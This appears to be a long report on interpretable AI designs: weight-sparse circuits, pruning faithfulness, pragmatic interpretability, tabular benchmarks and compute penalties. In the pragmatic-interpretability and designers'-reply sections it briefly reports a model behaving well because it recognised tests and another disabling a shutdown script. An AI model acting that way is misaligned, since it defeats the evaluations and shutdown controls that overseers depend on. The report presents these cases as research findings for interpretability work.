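For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest part of the network that can still perform it. The algorithm puts an on-off switch on every node, meaning a neuron, a channel within an attention mechanism, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the list of numbers that passes through the model. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training data. The algorithm then adjusts the switches to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on, much as CORELS penalizes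 each rule. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights that connect them, called edges, form the circuit. The researchers consider a model more interpretable if its circuits have fewer edges on average.

### Closing a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw on a whiteboard. For example, the model might read `print("hello` and have to finish the line.

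1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, passing over the words in between.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from the opening mark to the current position.
4. The value is positive, so the model predicts a double mark. If it were negative, the model would predict a single one.

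Gao and colleagues found that the model still closed quotations correctly when they froze everything outside the circuit, but failed when they removed only the circuit's nodes. The circuit's four central components have only 41 connections to the whole network, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so someone might have found the mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. For illustration, two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100 tokens, which could fall below the threshold. The researchers therefore correctly predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, so the readable circuit had revealed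 a weakness in models that people could not read.

The bracket circuit is less tidy, though, because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without the task as a guide. They chose three circuits that looked simple to interpret by hand, and each took about a day. In its announcement of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of these models' computation remain uninterpreted.

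### What happens as the models grow

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Cutting the number of nonzero weights made circuits simpler but predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits simpler and predictions better. This is the best sign that networks can become more readable and more capable at the same time.

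So far the researchers have not been able to keep circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Steerling, by comparison, has 8 billion weights, most of them opaque. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of the field, still lists this limit and the extra compute as unsolved problems.

The tasks are also very simple. Commenting on Gao and colleagues' summary of the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

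### Whether the circuits are real

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) independently repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of its three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

He then ran the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason for the model to have learned such a rule. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can switch off thousands of nodes, so it can evidently create a behaviour as well as find one.

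In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned using only sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can also succeed by picking the pronoun that doesn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, as they would be if they used that shortcut.

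Drori froze unused nodes at zero instead of at their average because this gave smaller circuits, but he later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. He says his results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test of faithfulness, though they consider the shortfall modest.

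### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid pruning in a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They tested whether a short rule can state when a single weight matters, across all the text a model was trained on. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read the text at those places and proposed up to 100 rules, such as "the token is `import` or `from`".

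To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of what the model had lost and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. A rule that applied to more than half of all tokens did not count. They then tested the best rule on fresh text. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed, first on one fresh sample and then reliably across ten.

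| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives ranges of 17–35% against 5–9%, which match the looser column. The relative gap is larger in the stricter column. The sparse models stayed ahead whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although the percentages moved by up to 30 points.

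Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that people can explain the great majority of a sparse model's weights, but their count includes the zeros, which do nothing and so need no explanation. In the OpenAI model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule for when they matter. Many of these barely affect the output, but even among the most influential nonzero weights, only about a quarter had a reliable rule. The true share of weights that follow a rule may be higher, since the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not, for instance, to whether a phrase describes a person. The rules also don't show what a weight computes.

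### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At the low end of that range, a $300 million training run would cost $30 billion. Even if a funder covered that, the developer would still pay 100 times as much for every answer the model gave.

Some of the extra compute may be due to inexperience with the method. Many neurons stop contributing during training, and Gao and colleagues think their method is poor at trying out different sets of connections. It also starts with a dense network and thins it gradually, so much of the training takes as much compute as dense training. Drori's version of the code ran about three times faster in his tests. But Gao and colleagues think some of the extra compute is unavoidable, because chips handle solid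 blocks of numbers far more efficiently than scattered ones. They conclude that training interpretable frontier models with their method will be infeasible.

Gao and colleagues hope eventually to build one fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and to learn from it how such systems work in general. Unlike Guide Labs, they aren't offering a product to replace the models people use. Leo Gao, the lead author, writes in a short post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that he sees having to train a new model as a downside, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

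A less drastic constraint may take less compute. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a preprint from October, limits how many neurons in a layer can be active at once, as MoE-X does, and leaves most weights nonzero. It reports that its neurons mostly have single meanings and its circuits are compact, and that a moderate increase in width can offset the loss from extreme sparsity. Limiting activity makes each neuron respond to fewer things but does not guarantee that it has few connections, which is why Gao chose the constraint that takes more compute. The preprint presents its model as a testbed for interpretability methods.

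### Bridges to the models people use

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model beside an already trained dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention and feed-forward block. Each bridge has one part that translates the dense model's internal numbers into the sparse model's, and another that translates them back.

Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs hybrids, which begin a calculation in one model and finish it in the other, and penalises any hybrid whose predictions differ from the dense model's. There are too many mixtures of layers to train on all of them, so each hybrid switches models only once.

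An engineer can then edit a concept in the sparse model and carry the edit over to the dense one. Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model text that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse partner, they set the channel for the type of mark to the value it would have for a single quotation mark. When they translated this edit to the dense model, that model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A second edit, to whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

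These are preliminary results on very small models. For a frontier model, the researchers suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, because covering everything would cost too much. The sparse network would then be a post-hoc explanation of a dense one, with the usual risk that it reaches the same answers in a different way. OpenAI's announcement describes the work as a complement to post-hoc analysis, and suggests reducing the cost either by extracting circuits from existing dense models or by finding cheaper ways to train for interpretability.

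### Pragmatic interpretability

Many researchers doubt that anyone needs a fully readable network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now picks concrete safety problems and tries the simplest methods first, including reading a model's written reasoning.

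Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its internal activations that represented being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better. The researchers had repaired the safety test while understanding very little else about what was happening inside the model.

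Nanda and colleagues also expect full understanding to stay out of reach. Models now work through long reasoning and repeated use of tools, so a single answer can depend on thousands of steps. When researchers remove one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate and spoil the experiment. Sparse autoencoders still fail to reproduce a network's internal state exactly, and the error shows no sign of disappearing. Nanda and colleagues report some progress on interpretable-by-design models but "no signs that the techniques will become cheap enough" for frontier models.

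Advocates of pragmatic interpretability do not want ambitious work to stop, and call it one bet among several. But they urge other researchers to join them, including most of the people who could design readable networks. The *Pragmatic interpretability* page of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work full-time on this approach.

Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary neurons of dense language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and that researchers can trace circuits through them directly. If this holds widely, people can get some of the benefit of sparse circuits without training a new model.

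### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton gives a more general reason to expect interpretable designs to lose. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, while computation keeps getting cheaper.

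Chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in computer Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed ones.

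Sutton does not discuss interpretability. Of the designs here, his argument counts most against Steerling, whose named concepts come from outside the network, although the model also learns others of its own. Weight-sparse models learn their circuits from data, with no built-in knowledge of Python or anything else, and improve with scale, as Sutton recommends. But they get far less out of each unit of compute, and cheaper compute helps dense models just as much.

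His examples are also all contests over performance. Nobody at the chess match needed to know why the computer made a move, but a lender or a safety auditor needs to know the reasons for a model's output. His lesson is good evidence about which models will be most capable, but weaker evidence about which ones people should use when they must check the reasoning.

### The designers' reply

Advocates of readable networks answer that studying dense models after training takes few resources only because researchers give up on knowing whether their explanations are true. Gao and colleagues point out that existing methods explain a network by replacing parts of its computation with simpler substitutes that researchers only partly understand. The resulting circuits may reflect the substitutes as well as the network. They can also have thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, as in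 one well-known case.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* supports this with a test on a small network whose workings the researchers knew. Transcoders are a leading tool for tracing circuits in dense models. Where the network worked something out in several steps, the transcoders could represent it as a sum of single-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. If the network went from A to B and then from B to C, an auditor might see only A leading to C, and so wrongly predict how the network would respond if someone changed B.

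Drori's results show that the reply applies to OpenAI's circuits too, since pruning is a method applied after training. Sparse networks still have an advantage, because the connections in a proposed circuit are the network's own weights, which anyone can check directly. The only dispute is then over which connections matter in a given case. One commenter on Drori's post suggests switching off many different random sets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, so that a circuit that depends on one lucky combination would fail.

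Nanda and colleagues accept that explanations can mislead, but they no longer think that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. They test explanations with predictions that could turn out false. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its reasoning, guessed that unclear instructions were the cause, and stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then complied every time.

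This works when researchers can tell the explanations apart by experiment. Gao (2025) replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that mechanistic understanding is most useful when they can't. One such case could be a model that behaves well in every test because it recognises each one as a test. A readable network would be very useful there, but only if it were capable enough to behave this way, and nobody has yet built one that is.

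## Does parity on tabular data hold against today's best models, and does it carry over to text and images?

Rudin claimed in 2018 that interpretable models match black boxes on tabular data, when boosted trees were the strongest black boxes for such data. Researchers have since built stronger ones and better ways to compare models, and the claim holds much better for some datasets than for others.

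### Where readable models rank

The most careful comparison is TabArena, a public benchmark that its maintainers keep adding to. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) began with 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data, very small tables and tables made from images, among others. In 38 of the 51, the model predicts a category, such as whether a customer leaves, and in 13 it predicts a number, such as a house price.

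The readable models on the TabArena leaderboard are the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that Microsoft distributes, and a plain linear model. The leaderboard has no scorecards, rule lists or sparse trees, so its results can't be used to judge the simplest models that Rudin recommends.

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess, treating each dataset as a set of matches between models. A model 400 points ahead of another should beat it ten times for every loss. TabArena fixes the score of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, at 1,000 points.

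In June 2025, the best EBM entry had 1,292 points and ranked 22nd of 44. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese company Bairong's report on its own model, reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026. By then the EBM ranked 58th of 99 and the best linear model ranked 94th.

| Best entry of each model | All 51 datasets | Predicting categories | Predicting numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
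| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |

A model rated g points below another should beat it 1 / (1 + 10^(g/400)) of the time. The EBM should beat LightGBM on about 34% of the datasets with categories but only 11% of those with numbers. It should beat Kumo-Tabular, the leader, on fewer than 2% of all datasets. In June 2025, the EBM was 277 points behind the leader, so it should have won about 17% of the time.

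The comparison treats EBMs fairly in most ways. The designers of EBMs chose which settings to try, and some EBMs ran longer than the one-hour limit for other models. But the best EBM entry combines many separately tuned EBMs, which makes it harder to interpret than a single one. An EBM with default settings scored 1,192.

The main thing missing from TabArena is work on the data. Every model gets the same fixed table, so nobody can correct errors or add better columns after reading the model. Rudin's team made most of its gains on the New York power grid through such changes. Several of the researchers who run TabArena disclose that they also helped make models it tests, including TabPFN.

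### Networks trained on millions of artificial tables

Most of the recent progress comes from tabular foundation models. TabPFN was the first well-known one, and they are trained and used as follows:

1. A program draws a random web of causes and effects, in which each variable is a random function of the variables that feed into it.
2. It turns some of the variables into columns and one into the outcome, and generates rows. The result is a table that resembles real data but describes nothing.
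3. A transformer sees some of the rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the rest. Training adjusts its weights when it is wrong.
4. After millions of tables, an analyst gives the network a real one, such as past loans and whether people repaid them, together with new applicants. The network predicts their outcomes without any further training, much as a chatbot follows examples in a prompt.

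These networks are small. The one from Cheng and colleagues has about 29 million weights. The first stage of its training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 artificial tables per step, or 32 million tables in total. All of its training together took roughly 2,700 to 3,500 chip-hours, spread across eight chips.

Early versions of TabPFN handled only small tables. In 2025, its second version was clearly the best model in TabArena on datasets within its limits, including a maximum of 10,000 training rows. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), from Prior Labs, raised the row limit to 50,000. The company's *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) states that foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard tables. Prior Labs has a commercial interest in this claim, but the leaderboard supports it, since the top ten entries in October 2026 were all foundation models. The field is still moving quickly,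 and *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a November report on another such model, puts the newest leader at about 1,998 points.

Foundation models have therefore reopened a gap in the rankings, and they have also made black boxes easier to use. Rudin accepted that readable models can take more effort than black boxes, but analysts used to have to tune black boxes too. Now an analyst can load a table and, without tuning, usually get a better prediction than tuned boosted trees give.

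The new models are also hard to explain. Cheng and colleagues cite research which found that foundation models with different designs predict by comparing a new case with similar labelled ones. Millions of weights determine what counts as similar, so a loan officer would struggle to follow the comparison. Prior Labs can convert TabPFN-2.5 into a small neural network or a set of trees that keeps most of its accuracy, but neither is readable. A truly simple model trained to imitate the network would probably lose accuracy, for the reason Rudin and colleagues gave about imitating any black box.

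According to Cheng and colleagues, Kumo-Tabular leads LightGBM by 279 points on BeyondArena, a harder benchmark, compared with 547 on TabArena. BeyondArena has 142 datasets and includes tests in which models must predict later cases or cases from unseen groups, as a lender or hospital has to. It has no EBMs, and its best linear entry ranks 37th of 41.

### What the gap means in wrong decisions

Elo measures how often a model wins and counts a narrow win as much as a large one, so it is a poor guide to how much a lender would lose by choosing an interpretable model. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a critique of such rankings, explains that TabArena uses Elo because it gives every test equal influence, whatever the scale of the errors.

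In October 2026, TabArena also reported that the best method's error was on average 20.6% lower than the EBM's and 17.1% lower than LightGBM's. The gap varies widely between tables. One table records the noise that aircraft wings make in a wind tunnel, where physical laws determine most of the outcome. In the 2025 results, the EBM's typical error on that table was 1.94, while TabPFN's was 1.07, or 44% lower. On a table of 150,000 borrowers, the best model's error was only about 1.5% lower than the EBM's. Nine kinds of model, including EBMs, boosted trees and a foundation model, all had an AUC between 0.865 and 0.867.

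This pattern fits Semenova and colleagues' argument that simple models do well when chance affects the outcome, as when illness or job loss stops someone repaying a loan. The argument also explains why readable models do worse at predicting numbers in TabArena, where several of the tables contain physical measurements.

To turn AUC into decisions, suppose that 1,000 of every 10,000 cases are bad, such as borrowers who will default, and that staff refuse the 2,000 cases with the highest predicted risk. If the scores of good and bad cases follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.865 means that staff catch about 693 bad cases and wrongly refuse 1,307 good ones, so 1,615 decisions are wrong. At 0.867, they catch four more bad cases and wrongly refuse four fewer good ones, which reduces the number of wrong decisions to 1,607.

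The table applies the same assumptions to five TabArena datasets. It compares the better of the two readable models with the best single opaque model, using AUCs from the 2025 paper.

| What the model predicts | Rows | Readable model | Opaque model | Wrong decisions per 10,000 with the opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble repaying credit | 150,000 | 0.865 (EBM) | 0.867 | 8 fewer |
| Return to hospital, for diabetic patients | 71,518 | 0.665 (EBM) | 0.672 | 18 fewer |
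| Access rights of Amazon employees | 32,769 | 0.851 (linear) | 0.883 | 126 fewer |
| Customers leaving a bank | 10,000 | 0.864 (EBM) | 0.874 | 40 fewer |
| Whether someone is a good customer | 1,723 | 0.751 (EBM) | 0.748 | 9 more |

The gap does not grow steadily with table size, since it is small for the largest table and reversed for the smallest. The differences in the first, second and last rows are no bigger than the usual variation between test sets. The exception is the Amazon table, where all the columns are categories and CatBoost, an algorithm designed for categories, did far better than everything else. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that gaps can also be large because additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features in combination, though they remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones.

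A bank could reasonably accept eight more mistakes in 10,000 in exchange for a model that it can check, and might make up for them by correcting its records. Newer foundation models may have raised some of the opaque scores since 2025, but nine kinds of model tied on the credit data, which suggests there is little to gain there. Rudin's claim therefore holds for noisy decisions about people, where she mainly applies it. It doesn't hold for tabular data in general, and the exceptions have become larger since she made it.

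### Why pixels and words are different

Erickson and colleagues found at least 16 image datasets of handwritten digits or letters in earlier tabular benchmarks. Putting pixels into columns doesn't give the columns a consistent meaning. In a loan table, the column for recent credit inquiries means the same thing for every applicant, but in a set of bird photographs, the same pixel might show a beak in one picture and the sky in the next. Even moving the camera slightly changes which pixel shows what.

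A scorecard for photographs would have to give points for the brightness of single pixels. Scoring pairs of values as well, as EBMs do, would not help much, because it takes far more than two pixels to show a beak. There would also be about 11 billion pairs, since a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers.

A word's meaning depends on its context, so "good" counts in favour of a product in one review and against it in another that says "not good". A simple model can use raw text only after someone or something turns it into reliable features, as Rudin's group had to do with the power grid's repair tickets. The opaque models are starting to take such records directly, and *TabPFN-3.5* reports the best results so far on benchmarks that mix ordinary columns with text and images.

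### Image classifiers with a readable last step

Readable image classifiers usually rely on an opaque network to find the features, and only the final decision is readable. Rudin's group extended the parity claim to these designs in its 2021 review, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which argues that many techniques gain a lot of interpretability without losing accuracy, even on the hardest image benchmarks.

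One of its examples is the prototype network, which bases its decision on comparisons of the form "this looks like that". *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the original design, ProtoPNet, from 2019:

1. A neural network turns the photograph into a grid and describes each square of the grid with a list of numbers.
2. A prototype layer compares every square with a set of learned prototypes. Each prototype corresponds to a patch of a real training photograph, so people can look at it.
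3. A linear layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each possible answer.

Suppose a photograph matches a red crest with a strength of 0.9 and a thick beak with a strength of 0.5, and the weights for "cardinal" are 2 and 1. The score for "cardinal" is then 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.3, and a birdwatcher can see how much each feature contributed.

The early results were uneven. On a standard test with 200 bird species, *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lists 79.2% accuracy for ProtoPNet and between 74.7% and 85.5% for three later designs. The prototypes are also less readable than they look. For example, one stood for both a bird's head and its wing. The paper scores each design on purity, or how consistently a prototype picks out one part of the bird, and the most accurate of the four designs scored only 0.35. People can see such a classifier's whole calculation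 and still be unsure what its terms mean. The paper's method lets people split prototypes that mix parts, which raised the purity of ten selected ones from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

Prototype networks have also been slow to move to larger datasets. Seven years after ProtoPNet, *ProtoQuant* (2026) still presents results on ImageNet-1K, a large, standard photo collection, as a key contribution.

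The best recent evidence of parity comes from concept-bottleneck classifiers. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps a strict bottleneck, with no side channel, and trains it to copy an opaque "teacher" network. This is meant to recover the accuracy that models often lose when they use a bottleneck.

*AnyBottle* (October 2026) also compares a concept bottleneck with an opaque teacher, but without needing people to label the concepts. Across six image datasets, it matched the teacher's accuracy on most, beat it on one with 102 kinds of flower, and came within two points on dog breeds and skin conditions. This is close to parity, although its designers ran the tests themselves. The result also depends on how good the teacher is, and they describe the one for skin conditions as weak. A hospital would want to know how the readable classifier compares with the best opaque one it could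 buy.

These classifiers make image recognition only partly interpretable, because an opaque network still decides whether the crest is red. Their accuracy also depends on opaque models. When someone trains a better one, bottleneck designers can use it as a new teacher, so they benefit from black-box research and have little reason to want it to slow down.

Text is harder still, because a language model has to handle any question, while a bird classifier handles only one and can do so with a fairly short list of concepts. Even Steerling-8B, which has many thousands of concepts, lets some information bypass them and performs worse than the most similar opaque model.

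## How large is the gap when it is stated as lost compute?

A lender can convert a gap in accuracy into a number of wrong decisions. Language models have no single use like this, and a difference of a few hundredths in pretraining loss means little to most people. Compute is a more useful unit because a developer would have to buy more of it to close the gap. Some differences in loss that look small are large when measured this way.

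### From loss to compute

The effective-compute penalty, m, is the compute used to train an interpretable model divided by the compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss. Researchers often train an interpretable model with a given amount of compute, then estimate how much a dense model would have needed to do as well. If a tenth would have been enough, m is 10.

To get m from a gap in loss, they need to know how quickly loss falls as compute grows. Over a limited range it roughly follows

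L = a × C^(−k)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and k are constants. Guide Labs estimated k for its four families of small models, and got values from 0.053 to 0.072, with 0.060 for an ordinary left-to-right model. That last exponent corresponds to the 13% fall in loss for ten times the compute in the company's scaling study.

Suppose an interpretable model's loss is higher by a fraction g at every compute budget, so its curve is (1 + g) × a × C^(−k). Let Cᵢ be the compute it uses and C_d the compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss.

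1. Equal loss means that (1 + g) × a × Cᵢ^(−k) = a × C_d^(−k).
2. Cancelling a and rearranging gives (Cᵢ / C_d)^k = 1 + g.
3. Raising both sides to the power 1/k gives m = (1 + g)^(1/k).

When k is 0.06, the exponent is 16.7, so a small gap in loss becomes a large gap in compute. A loss 3% higher corresponds to a factor of 1.03^16.7, or about 1.6, in compute, and a loss 10% higher corresponds to a factor of about 4.9. The table shows how much these factors depend on k.

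| Loss is higher by | Penalty if k = 0.05 | Penalty if k = 0.06 | Penalty if k = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 15% | 16 | 10 | 7.4 |

The exponent k has to come from the same measure of loss as the gap. This matters most for diffusion models like Steerling, which learn by filling in hidden words. k was 0.12 when Guide Labs hid 10% of the words and 0.013 when it hid 90%, because a model with almost no context gains little from extra training. A 3% gap in loss would mean a compute penalty of 1.3 times with 10% of the words hidden and 9.7 times with 90% hidden.

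The formula also ignores the part of the loss that more compute can't remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Guide Labs puts this floor at about 1.86 for its ordinary left-to-right model, with a wide margin of error. On a curve with that floor, a 3% gap might be equivalent to a 1.6-fold difference in compute when the dense model's loss is 2.8, but a 2.7-fold difference when it has fallen to 2.2. A gap that stays at 3% as models improve is therefore equivalent to losing a growing share of the compute.

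### What the published measurements come to

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes an early attempt to make neurons readable by changing the calculation each one performs. Each neuron's input is multiplied by its share of the layer's total, using the same formula that a router uses to turn scores into shares. If four neurons receive inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1, their outputs are about 2, 0, 2 and 0. A concept that puts 4 into a single neuron keeps almost all its strength, while one that puts 1 into each of four neurons is cut to a quarter in each. The design therefore favors giving an important concept its own neuron.

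This change alone made a model perform only as well as an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller, and it hurt larger models more. If both models train on the same text, their compute is roughly proportional to their size, so the changed model uses roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much compute as an ordinary model that performs equally well.

Elhage and colleagues then added a step that rescales each layer's output to a standard size, and the penalty almost disappeared. In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear meaning for 60% of the neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models, although the improvement was smaller in the largest models. But the rescaling also enlarges the faint signals of concepts spread over many neurons, so superposition can continue. Elhage and colleagues think this is at least part of why performance recovered. The penalty is probably low partly because the design leaves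 some of the network harder to read than before.

A sparse autoencoder allows a similar measurement on a finished model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. They replaced GPT-4's internal state at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers on it. The resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, a tenfold compute penalty.

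This reconstruction scored 98.2% on the usual measure, which made it look nearly perfect. That measure compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by setting the layer's state to zero, which ruins the model. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and the loss with a zeroed layer is 12. Recovering 98.2% of the difference still leaves a loss of 2.18, which is 9% too high, and with k at 0.06 the compute penalty is about 4. For this reason, the researchers proposed compute as the more natural measure.

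A tenfold compute penalty is high for an autoencoder that describes the state at only one layer and leaves the calculations before and after it opaque. Replacing the state at many layers would presumably add more errors. But this penalty comes from describing GPT-4 after training, and a network trained from the start to use interpretable features might lose less.

Weight-sparse networks have the largest published compute penalty, which OpenAI's researchers estimated at 100 to 1,000 times for their small Python models. These had about eight layers and read 256 tokens at a time. Gao and colleagues found that training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a developer who recovers performance this way gives up some readability.

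At the other end, *Sparsely Gated Tiny Linear Experts* describes a design with hardly any penalty. It replaces the transformer's feed-forward blocks with many tiny experts, each of which only computes weighted sums, and runs a few of them at a time. In tests on models of up to 4 billion weights, trained at four compute budgets, the design predicted text competitively with dense blocks and an ordinary mixture of experts. Matching the budgets is the right way to measure lost compute. But the design does not change attention, and only a small case study has tested whether people can understand what the new blocks compute.

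### Why Steerling's penalty is still unknown

Guide Labs' scaling study was almost the experiment needed to calculate the concept layer's compute penalty, because three of the compute budgets were nearly the same with and without the layer. However, the company published the losses only as points on a chart and gave the slopes of the fitted lines but not their heights, so the distance between the lines can't be calculated from the published figures. Estimating the points by eye does not help much, since a 1% error in the loss changes the penalty by about 18%, and the gap itself may be only a few percent.

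The company's forecast of Steerling's loss does not rule out a modest compute penalty, because the forecast's error of about 4% corresponds to roughly a factor of two in compute.

A minimum does follow from the company's formulas for counting operations. They give the extra arithmetic that the concept layer needs for each token, assuming the list of concepts stays the same:

| Weights in the transformer | Extra operations per token |
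|---|---|
| 9 million | 191% |
| 87 million | 52% |
| 1.5 billion | 10% |
| 8 billion (Steerling) | 3% |

Steerling's penalty is therefore at least 1.03 unless the layer improves predictions. Worse predictions would raise it further, and a loss just 3% higher would bring it to about 1.6. A longer list of concepts would also raise the minimum. With a million named concepts, stored as they are now, the layer would add about 90% to the arithmetic.

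The penalty would probably be much higher without the residual. Guide Labs kept it because of a trial on a model with 1.5 billion weights, where removing the residual lowered the score on HellaSwag from about 36% to 31%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible of four endings, so guessing scores 25%, and the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing.

The measurements so far are:

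| Design | What people can read | Scale and task | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear units, without rescaling | More of the individual neurons | Anthropic's language models, 2022 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Sparse autoencoder inside GPT-4 | The state at one layer | 16 million features, general text | 10 |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Single connections, on simple tasks | Small models, Python code | 100 to 1,000 |
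| Tiny linear experts | Feed-forward blocks, in a small study | Up to 4 billion weights, general text | About 1 |
| Steerling's concept layer | The last step before the output | 8 billion weights, web text, code and mathematics | At least 1.03 |

Researchers measured these penalties in different ways, so their exact order means little. But all the low penalties come from designs that leave most of the calculation opaque, and nobody has shown a low penalty for a network that people can follow from end to end.

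### From compute to years

A penalty also means a delay. Developers spend more on training each year, and better methods let them get more from the same compute. If the two together multiply effective compute by G each year, a developer with a penalty of m reaches the dense models' present level after

delay = log m / log G

years. Suppose that compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, so that G is 15. A penalty of 100 then means a delay of about 1.7 years, and a penalty of 1,000 means about 2.6 years.

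Those rates are round numbers for the early 2020s and may not last. Growing fivefold every year for three years takes 125 times as much compute, which someone has to pay for and power. The next table therefore also shows a slow case, in which compute and efficiency each double every year, and a fast case, in which compute grows sixfold and efficiency fivefold every year. These are assumptions to show a range, not forecasts.

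| Penalty | Slow (G = 4) | Middle (G = 15) | Fast (G = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 1.7 years | 10 months | 8 months |
| 100 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 | 5.0 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |

When progress slows, the delay in years grows because the same difference in capability between the two models takes longer to make up.

The calculation assumes that the interpretable project spends as much as the leading dense one. If it does, even a delay of 2.6 years may sound tolerable, since plenty of people would be content with a model as good as the best one from 2.6 years ago. But a project with a hundredth of that budget and a penalty of 10 is behind by a factor of 1,000, so in the middle case its delay is 2.6 years instead of 10 months.

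### Constant and growing penalties

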